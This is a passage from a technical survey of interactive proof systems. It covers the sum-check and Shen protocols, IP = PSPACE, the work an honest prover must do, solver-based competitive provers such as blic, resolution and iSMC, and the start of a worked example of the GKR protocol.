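The machine is deterministic, so at most one midpoint works and the sum is always 0 or 1. If a polynomial represents a single step, the formula extends Rₖ to other field values. The degrees do not grow with k, because the variables for A occur only in the first factor and those for B only in the second.

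If a memory state has s bits, sum-check removes the sum over M in about s rounds. This leaves a claim about the product Rₖ(A, M) · Rₖ(M, B). The prover then sends a one-variable polynomial that gives Rₖ along the line through (A, M) and (M, B). The verifier checks the product and picks a random point on the line, which leaves one claim about Rₖ. This step corresponds to "for each of the two halves" in the translation to TQBF. After k levels the claim concerns a single step of the machine, which the verifier can check alone. Since k is at most of order s, the number of rounds is at most of order s².

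### Why interactive proofs reach no further

The converse follows from the tree of conversations in Bun's notes, but if the verifier keeps its coins secret, the prover must give the same reply to all coin sequences that have led to the same conversation so far. Counting coin sequences is therefore easiest.

Suppose a fixed verifier tosses c coins on a fixed input. For each partial conversation h, N(h) is the largest number of coin sequences consistent with h on which a prover can make the verifier accept.

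- If h is complete, N(h) is the number of coin sequences with which the verifier sends exactly its messages in h and then accepts.
- If the prover speaks next, N(h) is the largest value of N after any possible message.
- If the verifier speaks next, N(h) is the sum of N over all its possible messages, because each coin sequence leads to exactly one of them.

At the start of the conversation, the highest probability with which any prover can make the verifier accept is N/2ᶜ. A prover that tosses its own coins cannot do better, because its acceptance probability is an average over those of deterministic strategies.

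In the protocol for squares modulo 15, the verifier chooses one of eight numbers z and flips a coin, so there are 16 possible sequences of choices. When the prover truthfully claims that 2 is not a square, each of the four possible messages comes from four sequences, and the right reply wins all of them. The winning sequences total 16, so the prover wins with probability 1. When the prover falsely claims that 4 is not a square, each of the two possible messages comes from eight sequences, and any reply wins only four of them. The winning sequences total 8, so the prover wins with probability 1/2.

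A program that computes N one branch at a time stores only the messages on the current branch and the best value or sum found so far for each. With 100 messages of 1,000 bits and 10,000 coin tosses, this takes about 1.1 million bits plus a little working space, even though there are 2^100,000 possible conversations. The resulting probability determines the answer, so every problem with an interactive proof lies in PSPACE, and the two classes are equal.

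The same calculation finds the best prover's replies, since the prover only has to choose a message with the highest N. As Katz notes, a prover with polynomial memory and unlimited time therefore does as well as one with unlimited computing power. The equality also lets us replace a protocol whose verifier needs secret coins or sometimes rejects true claims. We can translate the problem into TQBF and use Shen's protocol, in which the coins are public and an honest prover always convinces the verifier of a true claim.

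### How many messages are necessary

Shen's protocol needs order n² rounds, and a fixed number is probably not enough for classical messages. Earlier results show that any protocol with a fixed number of messages can be shortened to two, where the verifier sends random coins and the prover replies. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos showed that such protocols are unlikely to cover even coNP, and Wu's *The sum-check protocol* contains a short proof. If two messages were enough for coNP, a prover could establish "there is an a such that for every b …" by sending a and then running a two-message protocol for the rest. The whole protocol would still have a fixed number of messages, so it could be shortened to two. A two-message protocol in which the honest prover always succeeds establishes a claim of the form "for every sequence of coins there is a reply". Every "there is, for all" claim would then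 also be a "for all, there is" claim, and any fixed number of alternations would reduce to two.

John Watrous proved in *PSPACE has 2-round quantum interactive proof systems* (1999) that three quantum messages suffice for all of PSPACE. The prover sends complete sum-check conversations in superposition, and a quantum verifier can detect whether the prover fitted its polynomials to random points that it should not yet have known. *Two-message quantum interactive proofs are in PSPACE* (2009) showed that two quantum messages can prove nothing outside PSPACE, and Rahul Jain, Zhengfeng Ji, Sarvagya Upadhyay and Watrous then showed the same for polynomially many messages in *QIP = PSPACE* (2009). Whether two messages suffice for all of PSPACE remained open until November 2026, when Liu, who used language models throughout the work, proved that they do, so QIP(2) = PSPACE. The proof turns one round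 of Shen's protocol into a random procedure. If the formula is true, some distribution of inputs makes the procedure's output exactly uniform, and if it is false, every distribution leaves a measurable deviation. The verifier tests this by sending the prover one qubit from each of a set of entangled pairs and checking the reply against the qubits it kept.

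## How much work the honest prover must do

In the classical protocols, the honest prover takes exponential time. Some of this work is needed just to solve a hard problem. The protocols add the rest, and they can require far more work than a good algorithm needs to find the answer.

### Playing both parts

If a problem has an interactive proof whose honest prover runs in polynomial time, the verifier doesn't need a separate prover. It can run the honest prover's program itself, simulate the exchange of messages, and check whether the verifier's side accepts.

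- If the claim is true, completeness guarantees acceptance with probability at least 2/3.
- If the claim is false, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability above 1/3. The honest prover's program is one of these provers, even though it was designed for true claims, so the limit applies to it too.

If the honest prover runs in polynomial time, the verifier can simulate it and solve the problem alone in randomized polynomial time. In general, an honest prover with running time t yields a randomized algorithm with running time t plus a polynomial, so proving cannot be much faster than solving.

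Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, so every problem in coNP can be translated into it. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) notes that a polynomial-time prover for such a problem would give every problem in NP a fast randomized algorithm. A polynomial-time prover for TQBF would do the same for every problem in PSPACE. Few theorists believe that such algorithms exist, but nobody has proved that they don't.

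Using an argument, which is sound only against computationally limited cheating provers, doesn't help, because a polynomial-time honest prover is itself computationally limited and the weaker guarantee still applies to it. Giving the prover private information helps, because the verifier can simulate the prover only if both start from the same input. In the protocol for squares, a prover that knows the factors of m answers quickly, but the verifier cannot run that prover's program without the factors.

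The least work an honest prover must do depends on how fast the best algorithm can be. The randomized version of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) implied that every honest prover for unsatisfiability needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some c > 0, but OpenAI refuted ETH in October 2026. For formulas with m clauses of any fixed maximum length, OpenAI's algorithm takes time (n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n), according to Computational Complexity, and it also counts the satisfying assignments. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes ETH with an algorithm that also counts them, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a simpler refutation followed within a month. A prover for unsatisfiability may still need more than polynomial time, but ETH can no longer be used to prove a lower bound of the form 2ᶜⁿ.

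### The truth-table prover

To calculate its first sum-check message, the textbook prover goes through all settings of the n − 1 variables after x₁ one by one. For a single value of the open variable X, this takes:

| Variables | Terms in the first sum | Time at a billion terms per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 524,288 | half a millisecond |
| 50 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 days |
| 100 | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 20 trillion years |

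A polynomial of degree d requires d + 1 such sums. Each round has half as many terms as the one before, so the first message takes about half the total work.

The new counting algorithms do not change these figures. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Even for larger formulas, a faster way to count does not necessarily make the prover faster, because from the second round on the prover must sum a polynomial that contains random field elements. Rewriting such a sum as an ordinary count adds many variables, and an algorithm that is subexponential in the larger number of variables can still take more than 2ⁿ steps.

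The textbook prover takes just as long on easy formulas. Consider

x₁ AND (NOT x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₂ OR x₃) AND … AND (NOT x₉₉ OR x₁₀₀) AND NOT x₁₀₀

The first clause makes x₁ true, the second then makes x₂ true, and so on up to x₁₀₀, but the last clause requires x₁₀₀ to be false. A solver finds this contradiction in about a hundred steps, while the textbook prover needs trillions of years.

A better prover could do less work here, because the protocol prescribes which polynomial to send but not how to calculate it. If we sum over x₁₀₀ first, the last two clauses reduce to 1 − x₉₉. Summing over x₉₉ then leaves 1 − x₉₈, and after 99 such steps we have the honest first message, X − X².

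Some easy formulas offer no such shortcut. Take any formula ψ in the variables x₂, …, xₙ and put "x₁ AND NOT x₁" in front of it. The result is obviously unsatisfiable. Its polynomial is x₁(1 − x₁) times the polynomial of ψ, so the honest first message is

N(X − X²), where N is the number of satisfying assignments of ψ.

If ψ is "x₂ OR x₃", for example, the message is 3X − 3X². The prover has to count the satisfying assignments of an arbitrary formula to prove that an obvious contradiction is unsatisfiable. It cannot send 0 instead, because the verifier would almost certainly catch the false polynomial. The prover's work also depends on the order of the variables. If x₁ came last, every message before the final round would be 0.

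Shen's protocol for quantified formulas can require much more work if the prover calculates its messages carelessly. Each quantifier and each linearization combines two values of the polynomial to its right. A program that always computes both doubles its work at every operator, so a formula with 60 variables, which has 1,890 operators, takes about 10⁵⁶⁹ steps. But linearization in x replaces a polynomial p with (1 − x)p(0) + xp(1), so when x is 0 or 1, one of the two values is multiplied by zero and the program can skip it. The work then doubles only once per variable, and each value takes about 2⁶⁰, or 10¹⁸, evaluations of the original polynomial.

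### Prover time compared with T and S

Many claims about computations start out as claims about programs rather than formulas, such as that a program that runs for T steps and uses S bits of memory ends with a certain output. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, give the classical prover's time for such a claim as 2^Ω(S log S), or at least 2^(cS log S) for some constant c > 0. This bound does not depend on T, so a short computation takes the prover as long to prove as a long one with the same memory.

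The proof that starts directly from the computation uses a polynomial Rₖ(A, B) that is 1 if memory state A leads to memory state B in 2ᵏ steps. The computation visits at most T + 1 of the 2ˢ possible states. But at a random point of the field, Rₖ depends on its values for all pairs of states, including states that the program never reaches, and a straightforward prover works out where each state leads. Tabulating the polynomial takes even more work, because a polynomial in S variables over a field with at least S elements has at least Sˢ = 2^(S log S) values.

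Suppose a program uses 1,000 bits of memory. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the prover takes about 10³⁰⁰⁰ steps, whatever the program's own running time:

| Steps in the computation, T | Prover's steps as a power of T |
|---|---|
| 10⁶ | T⁵⁰⁰ |
| 10³⁰ | T¹⁰⁰ |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10³⁰¹ | T¹⁰ |

A verifier that can run a million steps should run a program of that length itself, and a computation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is infeasible even for the prover. The blow-up matters most for computations between these extremes that a powerful machine can carry out but the verifier cannot. Newer protocols keep the prover's time polynomial in T for some of these computations, and Chen and colleagues extended the protocols to more of them in June 2026.

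### When the power to decide is enough

We can measure a prover by its running time or by what it must be able to do. By the simulation argument, it must at least be able to decide the problem. In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1992) asked whether this ability is also enough. They gave the honest prover polynomial time and an oracle that decides any instance of the problem. They called proof systems with such provers "competitive", a word that more recent work uses for provers that keep pace with a particular solving algorithm.

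For satisfiability, the prover needs only the oracle. It asks whether the formula remains satisfiable with x₁ set to true. If so, it keeps that value, and otherwise it sets x₁ to false. It repeats this for each remaining variable in turn, keeping the values already chosen, and after n questions it has a satisfying assignment to show the verifier.

In the protocol for permanents, the prover can get the permanents of the smaller matrices directly from an oracle for permanents. When the verifier merges two claims, the prover queries the oracle for the permanent at N + 1 values of X and fits a polynomial through the answers. The same oracle is enough for the problems that fast algorithms can solve with access to exact counts, since each translates into questions about counts.

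TQBF works for a more general reason. A prover can compute its best replies in polynomial memory, so deciding whether a given bit of the next honest message is 1 is a problem in PSPACE. That problem translates into a quantified formula, and the oracle decides whether the formula is true, so the prover can obtain its messages one bit at a time. In the earlier example with 60 variables, the half-megabyte of messages takes about four million questions.

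This count treats every question as a single step, but the formulas in those questions are longer than the original, and a real solver might need far more time for them. An oracle prover can therefore be efficient in Bellare and Goldwasser's sense and still be useless to someone whose solver happens to work well on one formula.

The work an honest prover must do can depend heavily on whether it has to prove that a number is a square modulo m or that it is not. A prover that recognizes squares modulo m can prove that a number is not a square. To prove that a number is a square, all the protocols that Bellare and Goldwasser knew required the prover to factor m, except for special m such as products of a fixed number of primes. Nobody knew how to factor with an oracle that only recognizes squares.

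### Problems that are harder to prove than to decide

Bellare and Goldwasser also showed that the power to decide a problem is probably not always enough for an honest prover, even in NP. They assumed that some problem has certificates checkable in doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2ᵏ) for inputs of length k, but that no randomized algorithm solves it in such a time. They turned it into a problem in NP by padding each input of length k with zeros to a total length of 2^(2ᵏ), so that checking a certificate takes only polynomial time in the padded length.

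Only 31 strings of length up to 65,536 have this form, because y can have at most four bits. If a fast prover could prove the padded problem's "yes" answers using an oracle for that problem, the verifier could again play both parts. It has no oracle, but it knows that the answer is "no" for every string of the wrong form. For the other 31, it can try all 2³¹ combinations of answers, which is fewer than n² for n = 65,536. If the prover asks about strings of length up to nᶜ, the number of combinations is still at most about n²ᶜ.

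When the claim is true, one of these runs uses the right answers and almost certainly accepts. When it is false, soundness applies to each run, and repeating the protocol makes the error so small that probably no run accepts. The padded problem would therefore have a fast randomized algorithm, and the original problem would have one that runs in doubly exponential time, which contradicts the assumption. *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems* uses a related simulation for protocols with one or more provers that draw on very little information.

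The padded problem is artificial. As a natural candidate, Bellare and Goldwasser suggested proving that a number is a square.

### Unsatisfiability and program checkers

Unsatisfiability is the most important problem for which nobody knows whether a prover needs more than the power to decide it. The best prover that Bellare and Goldwasser could cite, from Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, needs exact counts. An oracle for satisfiability is almost certainly not enough to run that prover, because the formula that begins with "x₁ AND NOT x₁" makes the prover reveal the exact count N. If a fast algorithm could obtain such counts from yes-or-no questions about satisfiability, then by Toda's theorem it could also decide every claim with a fixed number of alternations, which few theorists believe is possible. A different protocol for unsatisfiability might work with a less powerful prover.

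*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) studied a related problem with an easier soundness requirement. A *program checker* is a fast randomized algorithm that receives an input and a program that supposedly solves some problem. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker must give the right answer. If the program is wrong on the given input, the checker must either report an error or find the right answer. In both cases, the checker may fail with small probability.

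In program checking, the program being checked acts as the prover. Blum and Kannan observed that a problem has a checker that can run the program but not inspect its code if and only if both its "yes" and its "no" answers have interactive proofs that meet two conditions. First, the honest prover answers only questions of the form "is this a yes-instance?" Second, soundness has to hold only against provers whose answers are fixed in advance, because a faulty program, unlike a live prover, cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions.

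TQBF has a checker, because the verifier in Shen's protocol can get the prover's messages bit by bit from the program being checked, whether the claim is that the formula is true or false. For a satisfiability program, nobody knows how to check the answer "unsatisfiable", but the answer "satisfiable" is easy to check. The checker queries the program about one variable at a time until it has an assignment, and then tests that assignment directly.

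Mahmoody and Xiao (2009), in *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT*, connected this gap to seemingly unrelated questions, including one about Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Every finite game has one, and a proposed equilibrium is easy to check. Suppose a fast randomized algorithm could solve satisfiability with the help of an oracle that finds equilibria. A checker could then run this algorithm and find each equilibrium by putting satisfiability questions to the program under test. If any proposed equilibrium were wrong, the checker would report an error. If all were correct, the algorithm's answer would almost certainly be right.

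Mahmoody and Xiao showed in a similar way that satisfiability would have a checker if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, could be based on the hardness of NP by a reduction of this type. They took both results as a sign that such reductions will be hard to find, since the question about checkers had by then been open for twenty years. They added that theorists had no consensus on the answer.

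The question appears to still be open at the end of 2026. The refutation of ETH does not settle it, because a checker must run in polynomial time and the new algorithms do not. *Computationally Sound Proofs* offers a way around it by showing that if a special type of argument exists, then NP-complete problems have checkers in a broader sense.

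## Provers built on practical solvers

Solvers for hard logical problems need exponential time in the worst case, but they are often fast on the formulas people want to solve. A prover that goes through the whole truth table loses this advantage. Recent protocols start from a particular solving algorithm and let the prover reuse that algorithm's work.

Czerner and colleagues call a protocol *competitive* with an algorithm if, on every input x of length n, the honest prover takes at most poly(n) · T(x) steps, where T(x) is the algorithm's running time on x. The prover may still take exponential time on some inputs, but only on those where the algorithm does too.

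The practical motive for these provers is that conventional proofs can be very large. When a SAT solver, a program that looks for satisfying assignments, finds that a formula has none, it usually writes a proof, called a certificate, that another program can check line by line. In extreme cases these certificates fill hundreds of terabytes, which a client with a laptop cannot download from a server, let alone check. With an interactive proof, the client only has to ask the server a polynomial number of questions.

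### Decision diagrams as polynomials

A *binary decision diagram* is a flow chart for a Boolean function. Each node tests one variable and has a branch for 0 and a branch for 1, and every path ends at "true" or "false". All paths test the variables in the same order. The diagram stores identical parts only once and omits any test whose two branches lead to the same place. For a given order, each function has exactly one diagram. The diagram for "an odd number of these 60 variables are 1" needs at most two nodes per variable, one for each parity of the variables tested so far, while the truth table has 2⁶⁰ rows.

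In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) built a prover on the fact that these diagrams are also polynomials. A node that tests x, and whose branches for 0 and 1 have the polynomials u and v, has the polynomial (1 − x)u + xv. For "x and y differ", this gives (1 − x)y + x(1 − y), or x + y − 2xy. The result has degree at most 1 in each variable. Each Boolean function has only one such polynomial, so diagrams and polynomials correspond one to one. A program can evaluate the polynomial at any point of the field by visiting each node once.

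The polynomial also determines the number of satisfying assignments. Setting a variable to 1/2 averages the values at 0 and 1, so setting all n variables to 1/2 gives the count divided by 2ⁿ. In the example, two of the four assignments are satisfying, so the value is 1/2, which is 51 modulo 101.

### How the solver does the prover's work

The solver builds a diagram for each part of the formula, starting with single variables. It treats "for all x" as an AND of two copies of the subformula that follows, one with x = 0 and one with x = 1, and "there is x" as an OR of the same copies.

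The protocol runs in the opposite direction. The prover states the value of the whole formula with every free variable set to 1/2, and the two parties trace this claim back through the formula:

- **NOT:** a claim that NOT A has the value k becomes a claim that A has the value 1 − k.
- **AND and OR:** the prover states the values of both parts at the current point, and the verifier checks that they combine to the claimed value.
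- **Setting x to 0 or 1:** the verifier adds this value of x to the current point.
- **Linearization:** this follows every AND and OR, once for each variable, and works as in Shen's protocol, with polynomials of degree at most 2.

If several parts of the formula share a subformula, the verifier can end up with claims about it at different points. It merges these claims one variable at a time. For each claim, the prover sends a polynomial in that variable, and the verifier then sets the variable to the same random value in all of them. Once the points are the same, the claimed values must match too. Eventually only claims about single variables and constants remain, and the verifier checks these itself. For n variables and a formula with s parts, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 4ns/|F| and takes time of order n²s.

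Diagrams give the prover all the polynomials of degree 1. But before linearization, the product of two such polynomials can have degree 2, and no ordinary diagram represents it. Couillard and colleagues found these products in the solver's intermediate states. To compute u AND v, the solver starts with the pair (u, v). It splits this into a pair of 0-branches, (u₀, v₀), and a pair of 1-branches, (u₁, v₁), and continues down to "true" and "false". If we let each unfinished pair stand for the product of its two polynomials, splitting on x replaces uv with

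(1 − x)u₀v₀ + xu₁v₁

which is exactly the linearization of uv in x. The solver therefore only has to split all pairs for one variable before moving on to the next. For "(x OR y) AND (x and y differ)", it goes through these states:

| State | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| Start | (x + y − xy)(x + y − 2xy) |
| After splitting on x | (1 − x)y² + x(1 − y) |
| After splitting on y | (1 − x)y + x(1 − y) |

The last line is the finished diagram. It is the diagram for "x and y differ", since that condition already implies x OR y.

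If the solver takes time T, it produces all these polynomials in time of order T. Evaluating them at the verifier's points takes time of order nT in the basic version. The implementation reduces this to order T by storing intermediate values, which works because consecutive questions differ in only two variables.

The prover is only guaranteed to run about as fast as this particular solver. When an arbitrary formula ψ follows "x₁ AND NOT x₁", the diagram solver still builds a diagram for ψ, however large, and the prover needs that diagram to answer the verifier's questions about ψ. A solver that stops at the contradiction would finish without building it.

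### Results on quantified formulas

Couillard and colleagues tested their program, blic, on 172 false quantified formulas from a 2022 solver competition, allowing ten minutes for each. Blic solved 96. Among established solvers, CAQE solved 98 without producing certificates, while PGBDDQ solved 91 and DepQBF solved 87, both with certificates. The prover's overhead was about 2.8 times the time needed to compute the diagrams.

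They also compared blic with PGBDDQ, which uses diagrams too but writes conventional proofs, on formulas that describe a domino-placing game. For the true formulas, the results were:

| Game size | Solving and certifying, blic / PGBDDQ | Data for the verifier | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 s / 3.7 s | 1.2 / 8.5 MiB | 0.01 s / 3.8 s |
| 25 | 1.6 s / 261 s | 24 / 567 MiB | 0.14 s / 239 s |
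| 40 | 25 s / 4,864 s | 132 / 7,465 MiB | 0.95 s / 5,141 s |

PGBDDQ and its checker run in Python, a slow language, which explains part of the gap but not the difference in growth. From size 25 to size 40, checking time rose about sevenfold for blic and more than twentyfold for PGBDDQ.

The paper's abstract gives an error probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰, but the detailed results give a weaker bound of 10^−8.9, about 1 in 800 million. Without one family of formulas, the bound improves to 10^−11.6. The difference hardly matters, since running the verifier twice squares the error. The choice of formulas is a more serious limitation. Couillard and colleagues left out the competition track whose formulas have many variables, because diagram solvers do badly on them without further optimization.

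### Resolution and the cube trick

Modern SAT solvers produce proofs based on *resolution* and do not use decision diagrams. Resolution combines the clauses "x OR A" and "NOT x OR B" into "A OR B". The Davis–Putnam procedure from 1960 uses this rule to eliminate one variable at a time. It combines every clause containing x with every clause containing NOT x, then deletes all clauses containing x or NOT x. The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one was. If an empty clause remains after the last variable is eliminated, the original formula is unsatisfiable.

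The intermediate formulas can be exponentially long, so the verifier never sees them. The protocol starts with the value of the last formula and works backwards. For each elimination of x, the prover sends the earlier formula's polynomial with every variable except x fixed, and the verifier must calculate the later formula's value from it.

This is impossible with the usual arithmetic. In the version that suits resolution, a polynomial counts violated clauses. The literal x becomes 1 − x, NOT x becomes x, OR multiplies and AND adds. Let a be the sum of what remains of the clauses with x, b the same for those with NOT x, and c the sum of the other clauses. The polynomial before the step is

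a(1 − x) + bx + c = (b − a)x + (a + c)

and the value after it should be ab + c. But the verifier sees only two coefficients, which do not determine three unknowns. For example, a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and a = 1, b = 2, c = 0 both give x + 1, although the correct results are 1 and 2.

Czerner and colleagues solved this by turning NOT x into x³. On 0 and 1 nothing changes, but the polynomial is now

bx³ − ax + (a + c)

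and the verifier can read off a, b and c. In their worked example, the prover has to defend the value 1,456 and sends 54x³ − 27x + 25. The verifier reads a = 27, b = 54 and c = −2, and finds that 27 × 54 − 2 is indeed 1,456. It then draws a random x and continues with the earlier formula.

The exponent has to be 3 because resolution can leave a clause with the same variable twice. "x OR x" becomes (1 − x)² = 1 − 2x + x², which the verifier should simplify to 1 − x by replacing x² with x. If NOT x were x², this replacement would also change NOT x to x. With NOT x as x³, the verifier can replace x² with x, and x⁴ and x⁶ with x³. "x OR NOT x" then becomes x³ − x⁴, which simplifies to 0, as it should.

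Czerner and colleagues tested their program on 108 unsatisfiable formulas, which they generated from families that are hard for many solvers. It solved 79 within 20 minutes each. On these 79, the interactive prover was slower than plain Davis–Putnam by a nearly constant factor. Checking was about 10,000 times faster in total than checking the corresponding resolution proofs. The prover needs the intermediate formulas in reverse order, so it stores them all, and its memory use grew roughly with the square of the solver's.

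They estimate that a truth-table prover could handle at most 33 variables in the time their prover handled more than 50. The protocol keeps up with the solver it is built on, but that solver is more than sixty years old, and Kissat, a modern SAT solver, was about 100,000 times faster than their prover.

### Certifying a model checker

A model checker decides whether a system, such as a chip design, has a given property. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) applies the diagram protocol to properties written in computation tree logic. Formulas in this logic can alternate between "in every possible future" and "in some possible future", one nested inside the other, as in "whatever happens, the system can still return to its starting state".

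To find every state that can reach a good state, the checker starts with the set of good states and repeatedly adds every state that can reach the set in one step, until the set stops growing. It represents each set as a diagram. The prover sends the verifier a trace listing the diagram operations and the decisions made along the way, for example that the set was the same after the second and third steps.

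The verifier can check this without computing either set. Two Boolean functions are equal exactly when their polynomials of degree 1 in each variable are equal, so the verifier picks a random point and asks the prover for the value of each polynomial there. With n variables, the polynomials of two different functions have equal values at that point with probability at most n/|F|. The verifier then traces the two stated values back through the operations as before.

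The verifier's time is of order n²ℓ for a trace of ℓ operations, regardless of how large the diagrams are. The trace can be exponentially long if the set keeps growing for exponentially many steps. Doubling the number of system steps covered each time, as in the midpoint construction for PSPACE, would keep the trace's length polynomial, but it makes the solver much slower.

The experiments cover 53 hardware benchmarks, chosen because iSMC finished them within 15 minutes, so the averages leave out harder cases. On these benchmarks, iSMC's solver took on average 5.84 times as long as NuSMV, an established checker that does not produce certificates. Solving and proving together took about twice as long as solving alone. The verifier took at most 3.6 seconds, and its probability of error was below 3 in 10 million.

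On average, iSMC used one sixteenth as much memory as a version built on blic, partly because it certifies operations in the order the solver performs them and can then discard diagrams it no longer needs. However, this order reveals random points before the prover has sent the polynomials they should test. The protocol is then sound only if the prover answers each question without using earlier ones. That may be a fair assumption about a buggy program whose code is public, but not about a prover that is trying to cheat.

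### Arbitrary resolution proofs

Davis–Putnam combines every possible pair of clauses, while a modern solver derives only the clauses it needs. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, November 2026) presents a protocol for any resolution proof. The protocol describes the proof with three polynomials. One gives the clause at each position in the proof, and the other two give the positions of the two earlier clauses it follows from. Positions are written in binary, so 20 variables are enough to number a million clauses.

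The verifier checks that:

- the proof starts with the clauses of the formula and ends with the empty clause;
- every derived clause has exactly two sources, both of which come earlier;
- no assignment satisfies both sources of a clause and violates the clause itself.

Each condition becomes an expression that must equal zero everywhere. The expression for the last condition is the product of the two sources' polynomials, multiplied by 1 minus the derived clause's polynomial. The verifier tests these expressions at a random point and traces the claims back as in the diagram protocol.

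In the earlier protocols, the verifier can do the last evaluation itself because it has the formula. Here it needs values of the three polynomials that describe the proof, which it has never seen. A single cheating prover could invent values to fit its earlier answers. The verifier therefore asks for these values from an oracle, whose answers cannot depend on earlier questions, or from a second prover that cannot communicate with the first. It must also test that the oracle's answers come from, or nearly match, polynomials of degree 1 in each variable.

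For a resolution proof of length L, the prover spends time of order L on the main test and of order nL on the degree test. The verifier's time grows only with the length of the formula and the logarithm of L. The protocol also handles the formula that starts with "x₁ AND NOT x₁", whose proof needs a single resolution step. The prover and verifier only have to read the remaining clauses.

The second prover, or the oracle, gives the verifier additional power. The general problem behind the protocol is to decide whether there are polynomials that make a given expression zero everywhere. This problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose certificates may be exponentially long, so a protocol with one prover could solve it only if NEXP equals PSPACE.

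In tests on 2,890 formulas with up to 250 variables, all but 16 finished within an hour. On the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than a conventional checker and received about 1,000 times less data. The prover took about 150 times as long as PicoSAT, the solver that had found the proofs. The implementation omits the degree test and assumes the polynomials have the right form. A verifier also cannot tell whether a supposed oracle remembers earlier questions, so Czerner and colleagues recommend such protocols against faulty solvers but not malicious ones. Cryptography could commit the prover to its polynomials in advance, but the result would be an argument, which is sound only against computationally limited provers.

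### What modern solvers still lack

The leading SAT solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*. When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver derives a new clause that rules out the combination responsible. Resolution can justify these clauses, so the protocol with an oracle covers them in principle. The protocol also extends to a more compact format that merges many resolution steps into one. Whether any protocol with a single prover and no oracle can keep pace with clause learning is an open question.

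Modern solvers also use shortcuts that resolution cannot justify. They may add a clause that does not follow from the formula, as long as adding it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. DRAT, the proof format that almost all of them support, allows such steps. The protocol for resolution proofs rejects these steps because some assignment can satisfy all the earlier clauses and still violate the new one.

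Among these systems, the only competitive prover for quantified formulas relies on decision diagrams. CAQE and DepQBF work differently, and neither has a protocol of this kind. A prover for either solver would have to answer questions about random field elements using only what the solver learned during its search, which may have skipped most of the formula.

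## The Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol for shallow circuits

A prover that runs about as fast as a SAT solver still needs exponential time whenever the solver does. But many computations that people want to delegate are feasible for a powerful machine and too slow only for the client. A *doubly-efficient* interactive proof for such a computation has an honest prover that runs in polynomial time and a verifier that runs in time almost linear in the input length. The proof is sound even against cheating provers with unlimited computing power.

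*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) describes the first general construction, which the three had presented in 2008 and published in a journal in 2015. In one of its examples, volunteers search for large primes. A volunteer may report that a range contains none, and the organizers want to check this without repeating the search. Older protocols don't help, because their provers take more than polynomial time even for easy problems. The new protocol, usually called GKR, avoids this by proving one layer of the computation at a time instead of turning the whole computation into a single polynomial.

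### From one layer to the next

GKR treats the computation as a circuit whose gates add or multiply two numbers in a finite field. Arithmetization turns AND, OR and NOT into such gates. Layer 0 holds the output, layer D holds the n inputs, and each gate in layer i takes its two numbers from layer i + 1. D is the *depth* of the circuit, and S now stands for its number of gates, not for bits of memory.

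*Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (Jin, 2024) starts with two simple methods that fail. In the first, the verifier asks which two values produced the output, then which four values produced those, and so on, but the number of questions doubles with every layer. In the second, the verifier follows only one randomly chosen value at each layer. This takes little work, but a prover that lies about a single gate near the inputs almost always goes undetected. With 30 layers, the verifier would find the false gate about once in a billion attempts.

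GKR makes such lies easy to find by encoding each layer as a polynomial. The *low-degree extension* of layer i, written Vᵢ, is the polynomial that has degree at most 1 in each bit of the gate number and equals each gate's value at that gate's binary number. For two gates with values 3 and 15, it is 3 + 12z, where z is the gate's number. If the prover claims 16 for the second gate, the polynomial becomes 3 + 13z, which differs from the true one everywhere except at z = 0. Checking a random point therefore almost always reveals an error, even in a single gate.

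The verifier can't calculate Vᵢ without running the circuit, but it knows how neighbouring layers are related:

Vᵢ(z) = Σ [addᵢ(z, p, q)·(Vᵢ₊₁(p) + Vᵢ₊₁(q)) + multᵢ(z, p, q)·Vᵢ₊₁(p)·Vᵢ₊₁(q)]

The sum runs over all pairs of gates p and q in layer i + 1. The *wiring polynomials* addᵢ and multᵢ describe the circuit. The value of addᵢ(z, p, q) is 1 if gate z adds the values of gates p and q, and 0 otherwise, and multᵢ does the same for multiplication. If z is the number of an actual gate, the only term that can be nonzero is the one that computes that gate's value. Both sides of the formula have degree at most 1 in each bit of z, so they also agree at every other point of the field.

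Suppose the prover has to show that Vᵢ(z) has a certain value. The two parties proceed as follows:

1. They run the sum-check protocol on the formula. This replaces p and q with random points, so the verifier now needs Vᵢ₊₁(p) and Vᵢ₊₁(q) for its final check.
2. The prover states these two values, and the verifier checks that they fit the last sum-check message.
3. The prover sends a polynomial in t that gives Vᵢ₊₁ along the line (1 − t)p + tq. The verifier checks that it matches the stated values at t = 0 and t = 1. It then draws a random t and keeps only the claim about that point.

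These steps reduce one claim about layer i to one claim about layer i + 1. Without step 3, the number of claims would double with each layer. The protocol for permanents merges its claims about matrices in the same way. After D repetitions, the remaining claim is about the polynomial for the inputs, which the verifier can evaluate itself.

### A circuit with four inputs

Take the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 5. In layer 1, gate 0 adds the first two and gate 1 multiplies the last two, which gives 3 and 15. The output gate multiplies these results, so the prover claims 45. Both parties work modulo 101. The polynomials for the two lower layers are

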